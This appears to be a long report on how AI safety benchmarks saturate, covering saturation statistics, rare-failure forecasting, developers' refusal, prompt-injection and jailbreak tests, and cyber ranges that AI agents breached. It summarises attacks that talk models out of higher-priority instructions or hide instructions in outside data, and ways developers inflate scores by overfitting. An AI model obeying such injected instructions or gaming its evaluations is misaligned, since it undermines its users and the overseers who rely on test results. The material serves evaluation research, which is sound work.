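The same thing happens with real benchmarks. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model got 4 wrong and the fifth-best got 9 wrong. The published saturation index is 0.92, which counts as very high, but it would be 0.14, which counts as low, if the formula used all 500 items. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks in their study, only 18% stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but not for concluding that either can no longer distinguish between models.

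Using the full number of items doesn't fix the problem. Five models of equal ability would still get different scores by chance, and if their errors were independent, the gap between the best and the worst would average about 1.6 standard errors. That gives an *S* of about 0.07, which counts as low saturation, so the 0.06 in the table is about what five equally able models would produce.

On large tests, the default setting makes the opposite error, rating a test as highly saturated when it still separates models. If two models score 98% and 97% on 10,000 items, one has failed 200 times and the other 300 times. That gap is 4.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the default index is still 0.81, which counts as high saturation.

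The index also doesn't account for the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best score so far. LiveBench gets an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79%.

A team that has the individual responses, and not just the totals from a leaderboard, can do better by comparing two models item by item. Suppose one chatbot fails 8 of the 400 items and another fails 16. If the first one's 8 failures are all among the second one's 16, the two disagree on 8 items, and the first wins every time. For equally good models, a split that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. If their failures don't overlap at all, they disagree on 24 items and split them 16 to 8, which would happen about 15% of the time. The scores are 98% and 96% in both cases. (The team should choose which two models to compare before it sees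 the scores, because the best and worst of five will look different even if nothing separates them.)

### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues took most of the benchmarks from the reports that AI developers publish with their models. After 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, the team looked for properties associated with saturation.

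Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. That difference isn't statistically significant by itself, and age has a clearer effect only in a model that also accounts for the other properties.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index for the same scores. If the top scores are 98% and 96%, the default index is 0.87 for a test with 400 items and 0.50 for one with 10,000. More items do help to separate models that really differ, but the study can't show that large tests also stay informative longer for some other reason.

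Several popular remedies had no detectable effect. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and fixed templates made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of a similar age.

The most surprising result is that private test data didn't seem to help prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, which is sensible, but the evidence is very weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. On this simple count, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance even if none of the private benchmarks had been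 saturated. The study could hardly have detected a benefit from private data, and there are separate reasons to keep items private.

Few of the 60 benchmarks test safety. AIR-Bench does, covering risks named in regulations and company policies, and TruthfulQA arguably does too. Most of the others test knowledge, reasoning, coding or language. Safety scores don't rise as predictably as scores on those tests, so the link between a benchmark's age and saturation might be weaker for safety suites.

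### Safety sets already marked as saturated

Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a public collection of 92 million item-level responses from 270 benchmarks, includes a saturation status for individual benchmarks. Stanford AIMS marks the safety tests *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *XSTest* and *AIR-Bench 2024* as saturated, but not *OS-Harm*, which tests agents that operate a computer.

| Test | What it covers | Items | Models | Saturated? |
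| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests about severe harms | 100 | 81 | Yes |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, without attacks | 400 | 81 | Yes |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful lookalikes | 450 | 81 | Yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Risks from regulations and policies | 7,723 | 66 | Yes |
| OS-Harm | Agents using a computer | 512 | 7 | No |
| OR-Bench, small subset | Over-refusal, and harmful requests | 300 | 26 | Unknown |

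(The last row is a demonstration set from the over-refusal benchmark by Cui and colleagues, not the full 80,000 prompts.)

The labels are yes, no or unknown, with no figure for how close the top models are. This matters most for AIR-Bench. With 7,723 items and scores around 95%, a gap of about 0.7 points between two models would be statistically detectable. So either the best models have extremely close scores or the label just means that their scores are high.

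The responses labelled HarmBench come from an easier version of the test than the original. They are from the *HELM Safety* leaderboard (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which launched with five safety benchmarks and 24 models. HELM Safety gives each harmful request to the model directly, whereas the original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. A model that refuses nearly all the plain requests may do much worse when they are wrapped in attacks, so a saturated leaderboard doesn't mean that the original HarmBench is saturated too.

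A test can also be saturated at the top and still separate weaker models. Stanford AIMS fitted the Rasch model, the simplest version of IRT, to the 81 models' HarmBench results. When the fitted model was tested on results not used in the fitting, it gave a random pass a higher probability of passing than a random failure 92% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences in difficulty between items, but it shows that the results are far from random. HarmBench might still help a buyer choose between two small open-weight models, even if it would not help with a choice between the two best models.

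### When a perfect safety score is good news

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is welcome if it means that models have mastered the task. For a safety test, this is often the whole aim. If a suite consists of blunt requests for help with murder, it is better for all the leading models to score 100% than to score around 70% with differences that tell them apart. When they all score 100%, the problem that the suite was written to measure may be solved, and developers can still use the suite to detect regressions in later models.

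A perfect score is misleading if the models still differ on what the test is supposed to represent. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, blatantly harmful requests could not separate the four models, but expert attacks often broke two of them and never broke the other two. Anyone who judged the safeguards by the blatant requests would have thought the four models were equally secure.

When every model passes, the team can make small changes to the test to check whether it still tells the models apart. It could write new items at the same level, rephrase the old ones, run each item many times, or check the harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If every model still passes, the score probably reflects real success at that level. If some models start to fail, the old items had stopped showing a difference that already existed.

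A high score on a dangerous-capability test is never reassuring in this way. If every new model completes all of a company's hacking tasks, the test shows that they can do at least that much, but not how much more they can do.

### What zero failures can't rule out

When models rarely fail, the size of the test limits what it can detect. The formula for *S* does not work here because it gives a model with a perfect score a standard error of zero, even though some uncertainty remains.

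Suppose a chatbot passes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 1% is roughly the highest failure rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*.

The last column of this table shows how often at least one of 100 further independent attempts would succeed if the true rate were at that limit:

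| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | At least one failure in 100 more attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The first row is the easy tier of the invented company's suite, where both versions of the model refused all 50 harmful prompts. These limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Running one prompt 300 times doesn't show how the model would respond to a different prompt.

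Small differences near the ceiling can matter a great deal when an attacker keeps trying. At a break rate of 0.3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%, compared with 10% at a break rate of 0.1%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chances are 95% and 63%. These two models would score 99.7% and 99.9% on a leaderboard, and a tester would need roughly 8,000 attempts on each to have a good chance of telling them apart.

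*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, lists the number of attempts and the stopping rule among the details every safety test should specify. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a result means success per attempt, success at any point in a series, or the time until the first success.

The average rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. A break rate of 0.3% could mean that every prompt has a 0.3% chance of working, or that 3 prompts in 1,000 always work and the others never do. In both cases, an attacker who sends 100 different prompts has a 26% chance of at least one success. But if the attacker picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times, the chance is 26% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. A developer would also respond differently, since a few prompts that always work are much easier to find and fix than a small weakness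 to every prompt.

At rates this low, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real breaks. A judge with FAR.AI's false-alarm rate of 2.3% would report about seven breaks in 300 safe responses, so somebody has to read every reported break. Missed breaks are harder to catch. If a judge misses about 24% of real breaks, as FAR.AI's did, the upper limit on the break rate after 300 clean trials rises from 1% to 1.3%.

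### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Thirty thousand trials are expensive to run, but a popular chatbot may receive that many messages in minutes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict failures at a large scale from a small test that produced none.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on responses varying from run to run, so a request that a model refuses once might still work one time in 10,000. They call the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two models that both refuse all 300 prompts in a suite can have quite different elicitation probabilities, so comparing these probabilities may also separate models whose ordinary scores have saturated.

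Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger batch of requests will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the worst case grows in a regular way. They convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the relationship between *ψ* and the number of requests is close to a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

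Here *ψ* is the score that one request in *n* exceeds. The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the small test and extends the line.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 works one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then work about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one response each would almost certainly have found no successful requests.

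They calculate the total risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure across all the requests, as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, except that each request has its own probability. The total can come close to 1 even if no single request often causes a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote the requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind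 because they could lead a company to believe that a model is ready for release.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, because a forecast of one in 1,000 might really mean one in 100. In most of the experiments, the "behaviour" was a single harmful sentence, whose probability can be calculated directly from the model. This takes far less computation than generating thousands of responses, but a model could express the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 responses per request and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

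The method has two more limits that matter for safety suites. First, it assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, and a forecast from a fixed batch of prompts would then probably be too low. Second, the experiments covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, while a large deployment could involve a million times as many. The forecasts deserve more trust for ordinary users, whose requests change less quickly.

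### Looking at how models solve easy tasks

When models get the same score, an evaluator can also compare how they reached their answers. Two students may both get full marks on an exam even though one solved every problem in three lines and the other needed several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tests whether this kind of comparison can tell language models apart.

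The researchers recreated the problem with past releases. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A task counted as easy if the three best models in the older group all solved it. The researchers then collected transcripts in which the newer models had solved easy tasks, and tried to predict from them how well the same models would do on the harder tasks. Ordinary scores were no use for this because every transcript ended in a correct answer.

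Having a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which seemed to come from the more capable model worked best. The researchers set the scale using older models whose abilities they already knew. Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method cut the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, which means the typical error shrank by a factor of about 2.3. Scoring each transcript separately, measuring features such as length, and using a numerical summary of the text all did worse, and none improved on the baseline by a statistically significant amount.

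The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed every new model had the average ability of the older group. New models are usually better than that, so a forecast that assumed the usual rate of progress might have beaten it too.

The method also failed in some periods. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could go back to early 2024, the comparisons did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests. The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first models that reason at length before they answer. In mathematics, the judge underestimated them by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale, a large error because the standard deviation between models is often about 1. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the squared error but didn't solve the problem. So the method was least reliable when models had changed the most, which is when evaluators most need a warning.

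The comparisons were more dependable in coding and hacking, the only two areas where they beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. In the main test, hiding a model's reasoning made the predictions three to four times worse in both areas. This could be a serious problem with commercial models, since their developers usually keep the reasoning private. But when the researchers hid every model's reasoning, the comparisons still beat the baseline on all six commercial models they tried in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

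All of these experiments measured capability, not safety. The method could be useful for a saturated hacking test, as long as nobody treats a low prediction as proof that a model is harmless. It is much less clear that it would help with refusals, because two models may decline a request in nearly the same words, leaving the judge little to compare. Tests of agents look more promising, because a transcript could show that one model started on a forbidden action before it stopped, while another took no step towards it. Researchers would have to check whether such differences predict failures on harder safety tests.

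### Are tests wearing out faster?

Ulurmak and Kurban think it is still an open question whether benchmarks now saturate sooner than they used to, as many people in the field believe. They accept that researchers keep replacing old tests with harder ones, but say it would take a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated scores, and uncertainty estimates to show that benchmarks stay useful for less time.

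The study of 60 benchmarks can't show whether newer benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did, because it assessed them at one point in time. It found that 43% of the newest benchmarks were already saturated, but not how long they took to saturate or how quickly the older ones saturated when they were new. Most of the benchmarks also had to appear in at least five developers' reports to qualify. Some old tests that saturated within a year may have dropped out of use and never entered the sample, which would make old tests look more durable than they were.

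Akhtar and Reuel warn that a fixed list of benchmarks in a law or policy may go out of date faster than officials can revise it. A model could then meet the requirement with a score that much less safe models now also get.

For a single suite, the team can collect the evidence itself. It could save each model's responses with the date and settings, and decide before launch what would count as worn out, for example if a comparison on the same items fails to separate the top models in two consecutive rounds of testing. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend writing down beforehand whether the team will revise, expand or retire the suite when that happens, because once a company's own model is near the top of the ranking, the company has less reason to admit that the ranking is no longer informative.

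## What have developers and evaluators done when their tests became too easy?

In August 2025, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, that it would stop publishing one of its safety tests. The test consisted of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, such as hateful material or advice on breaking the law. OpenAI made this decision because recent models handled the requests almost perfectly, so the scores no longer showed small changes in safety.

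Replacing a refusal test like this one mostly makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. The problem is more serious when new models pass every item in a hacking or biology test, because the developer may have been relying on that test to show that its models weren't dangerous.

### OpenAI's harder conversations

OpenAI replaced the old set with one called Production Benchmarks, which it had first used a little earlier for its ChatGPT agent. Both sets cover several languages and use language models to judge the responses. But the new set's conversations run over many turns, and OpenAI designed it to produce lower scores.

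The new set soon revealed significant differences between models. On the old one, GPT-5's reasoning version scored slightly differently from its predecessor, o3, on requests for personal data, and OpenAI attributed the difference to noise. On the new one, GPT-5's faster version did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with illicit activity, but significantly worse on threatening hate and on sexual exploitation. Researchers read the responses about sexual exploitation and found that the violations were of low severity, which a pass-or-fail score can't show.

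The GPT-5 card reported results on both sets, so readers could compare the same models on each. OpenAI can keep running the old set privately to catch regressions, but outsiders can't check for them once OpenAI stops publishing the results.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described the conversations as representative of production data, meaning real use of its products. In the later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it said they were built around cases that existing models were not yet handling ideally. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench-Hard in a similar way, and both methods favour new models over the ones used to choose the items.

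OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in another test. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on a fixed set of attacks, which OpenAI collected from attacker models told to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected because the attacks targeted earlier models. So some of Astra's lead on that set probably comes from how OpenAI built the set.

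The harder conversations also included some bad test items. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the score for hate fell to 0.868, from 0.943 for the preceding model in the table. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translation. The score for extremism also fell, from 1.000 for three earlier models to 0.925. This decline may be noise, since OpenAI says that most of the declines on the card were not statistically significant.

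The categories and the metric have also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges hate with harassment and renames the violence category "gore". The GPT-6 Astra card, published two months later, replaces the old metric, "not unsafe", with a "safe completion rate" that explicitly covers the model's actions as well as its responses.

In each card, OpenAI reports scores for the new model and the latest versions of some earlier models. Readers can compare models within a table, but OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies, judges and datasets keep changing. Readers therefore can't track progress from GPT-5 to GPT-6 by lining up the published scores. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's card, Mowshowitz complains that readers often can't tell whether a score is good, partly because so many measurements are incompatible with earlier cards.

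### How often do models fail in ordinary use?

GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on harassment, so it failed about 18% of the hard conversations in that category. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did about as well as earlier models on most of the hard set, would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary use. The first rate is roughly 2,000 times the second. Both can be right because OpenAI chose the hard conversations for their difficulty and says their error rates don't represent average traffic.

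The lower figure comes from a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. It samples past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, has the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and uses an automated judge to label the new replies. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with what that model had done. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

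The simulation predicted two statistically significant changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Neither result is very reliable, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing several categories at once, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

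The simulation is a much better guide than the hard set to what ordinary users will encounter, but it doesn't show how people adapt to the new model, because the user's messages in each sampled conversation were responses to GPT-5.5 and the simulation stops after one new reply. It also excludes conversations with images and those from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

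Mowshowitz welcomes the greater attention to ordinary traffic, arguing that being able to trick a model into a hateful statement matters little if such statements are rare in practice. That seems right for hateful statements, but it would be a poor argument for weapons, where a single determined user could do enormous damage without noticeably changing the average.

The simulation has comparability problems too. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in that model's card, but then changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly check those forecasts against what happened after release.

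### A replacement that lasted about a month

OpenAI has also had to replace its tests of prompt injection. One test hid the attacker's instructions in data from connected services, such as email. A second used stronger attacks in searches and function calls. These are the shares of attacks that each model resisted:

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
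| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Dropped | Dropped |

The first test went from informative to nearly saturated in one model generation. The second still left room for improvement in July 2026, when the best of the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.946. In September, OpenAI dropped both, saying that recent models had saturated them. Either Astra closed most of the remaining gap on the second test, or OpenAI was using "saturated" loosely.

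By then, OpenAI already had a replacement. On 3 August, it had added results to the GPT-5.6 card from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new attacks. One part of this evaluation tests whether users can talk a model out of following its higher-priority instructions. A month later, Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks, and OpenAI described that part as saturated too. On attacks hidden in outside material, the success rate fell from 3.8% to 0.2%. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so a different attacker might succeed more often against Astra than these figures suggest.

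OpenAI's jailbreak tests give an attacker *n* attempts to talk a model past its refusals, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. When scores get too close to the ceiling, the team can increase *n* without writing anything new, which should help the tests stay informative for longer.

A larger budget also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. OpenAI noted in July that a high budget requires both the model and the judge to be reliable in every scenario, and called its results "directional rather than definitive".

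OpenAI seems to have handled the change in its health tests better. Its successive models scored about the same on HealthBench, which measures the quality and safety of health advice. GPT-5 scored 57.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, the score rose from 46.2 to 60.5.

OpenAI believes that the older test is approaching a noise ceiling, and says that gains on the newer one have been much better at predicting gains on other tests that it keeps separate. That evidence is internal, but a replacement test needs evidence of this kind, because a wider spread of scores could also come from measuring something irrelevant. OpenAI reported scores on both versions for eight models, so readers can see where the results differ.

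### Anthropic's standard and harder tests

Anthropic has tested harmful and harmless requests separately for some time. Its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has sections on requests that break Anthropic's rules, benign requests, ambiguous situations and multi-turn conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests of its safeguards.

The Opus 4.6 card presents the harder tests as part of a wider set of safeguard tests, which suggests that Anthropic added them to its existing tests instead of replacing those tests. Running both costs more, but the easy requests can still show whether a later model has become less safe. Keeping them also avoids a sudden drop in the headline score that readers might mistake for a decline in safety.

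The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to a "standard set of safety evaluations" covering Anthropic's usage rules, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Anthropic describes the results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Treating them as part of a trend since 2025 would be risky, because a developer can change the items in a set and still call it "standard".

These results also come from configurations with fewer safeguards than most users encounter. Anthropic ran the standard set on Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users and has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Fable 5.1, the version of the same model that most people use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next pair. OpenAI runs Production Benchmarks without its system-level safeguards. Both companies can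 therefore see how training has changed the model itself, but the scores don't show what would reach a user of the deployed system.

Four days after launching the 5.2 models, the company published recommendations for designing, running and reporting such tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A developer that changes its tests between releases therefore can't make this claim unless it runs both models on the same set.

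Anthropic's guidance defines a safety test as a measure of how prone a model is to contribute to harm, including how severe that harm is. Most of the scores in this section count failures without weighting them by severity, so they measure only part of this. The definition also covers users who mean no harm, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. A team that makes its suite harder only by adding attackers who are more cunning would leave those cases as easy as before.

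### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

Hacking tests have become too easy even faster. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Armadin's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the firm had dismissed those benchmarks as "totally saturated". Many were short puzzles with a known solution.

AISI's own four-level suite has 95 such puzzles. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on the expert tier, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. These scores still separate stronger models from weaker ones. But each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, while a real attacker has to combine many skills over hours or days.

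AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. In the earlier ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, and experts have arranged the weaknesses into a chain. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes two of them. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

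| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in a later report |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
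| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty, since models completed the 32-step range first. It is also a poor guide to how long a person would need. AISI's human-time estimates come from its narrower tasks.

Counting steps gives partial credit, so a range can show progress even among models that never finish it. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Counting complete attacks is a much noisier measure. Even if two models were equally good, a difference as large as 3 versus 6 successes in ten runs would occur more than a third of the time.

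A failure on a range can also be misleading. When Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Models also got further with more computation. AISI stopped its runs at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and expected better results with a higher limit.

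After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

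Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The model's true success rate is therefore probably at least 78%.

Some of the conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is appropriate for a test of capability, but the other two conditions make it harder to say how the model would do against a well-defended company. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the result was still serious enough for the National Cyber Security Centre to urge organisations to reassess their resilience now.

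Leaving out the planted route made Zero Energy more realistic, because the models had to find paths that the designers hadn't intended. It probably also made partial progress harder to score, since there was no intended chain of steps to count. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range and both Astra models always solve it, so completion rates separate the two generations but can't show which Astra model is the better hacker. Time and cost might show that, if AISI ran both models under the same conditions. AISI would need a different kind of range to learn how either model would cope with defenders who fight back.

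### What a passed danger test no longer shows

Developers usually can't let a model attempt something catastrophic to show that it would fail. Instead, they test it on an easier task that anyone capable of the catastrophe should also be able to do. If the model fails the easier task, they argue that it would fail the harder one too.

Once the person picks the padlock, the reason for believing that they aren't dangerous is gone. Their success doesn't prove that they are dangerous, because they may still be very bad at opening vaults.

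A saturated refusal test leaves a smaller gap in the evidence than a saturated capability test. If two models refuse every harmful request in a suite, the developer can't tell how much safer the newer one is, but it has good evidence that both refuse requests of that kind. If two models solve every hacking task, the developer has no upper limit on either model's ability. For each model, it then has to find a harder test that the model fails, find other evidence that the model falls short of the danger threshold, or act as if the model has the capability.

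OpenAI made one such claim in July 2026, when it rated GPT-5.6 below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Its evidence was that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find flaws and pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target alone. That evidence did not hold for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as Critical in September. AISI's later results support the different ratings, since GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

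OpenAI tightened its internal security once it had determined that Astra might reach the Critical level. In August 2025, it had similarly treated GPT-5's reasoning version as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability has to show that its safeguards work. Under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it applies to models that might help people acquire weapons of mass destruction, the company has to identify the most likely ways a model could help and put significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic then needs safeguard tests that are hard enough to show whether those obstacles hold. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, and that they can interfere with legitimate work.

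A developer that still claims its model is below a threshold has to explain which results support the claim. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers often don't do this. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold. According to the essay, Anthropic reported many scores but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. The essay also criticises Google DeepMind for sharing results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance or saying what result would change its conclusion.

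Anthropic's more recent biology tests are much harder, but it is still unclear what would count as crossing a threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop new weapons. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

For Mythos 5.2, it gave people 16 hours to work on open-ended problems with the model's help. One problem concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants in that exercise, 13 said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

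These figures suggest that the model saves people a lot of time, although the first figure depends on the participants' own impressions. The quality of the work is the main evidence that the model hasn't replaced a rare expert. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still makes subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea is.

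An open-ended exercise like this should take longer to saturate than a set of questions, because a score of 3 leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but asks what higher score would have counted as crossing it. If Anthropic hasn't already settled that internally and a team scores 5 with the next model, the company will have to decide what a 5 means when it already has a model it wants to release.

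## How can a suite be protected from overfitting?

Suppose the invented company's model refused 78% of the harmful prompts in the hard tier in June and refuses 96% of them in December. The model may have become safer, or it may just have become better at this particular test. *Overfitting* is when the score improves more than the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

### Three routes to a misleading score

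The most familiar route to overfitting is contamination, where test items or close variants get into the training data. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and published tests are on the web too. Reworded questions can also inflate scores, and filters that look for matching text miss them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions scored about as well as GPT-4. Refusal tests are especially exposed because the desired response is usually obvious from the prompt, so no answer key has to leak.

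A developer can also train on new examples that resemble the test. It might write 10,000 prompts that each bury a harmful request in a long, innocent task, and train the model to refuse them. This could be good safety training, but the hard tier would then show how the model handles a kind of prompt it was trained on, when the team wanted to know how it handles harmful requests in general.

Finally, a developer can get a misleading score without any relevant training, by testing many variants of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose it tests 50 variants on 300 items each, and all of them have a true pass rate of 90%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the highest of the 50 scores will on average be a little over two standard errors too high, at nearly 94%.

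| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, 300 items | Average excess of the best score, 3,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 500 | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

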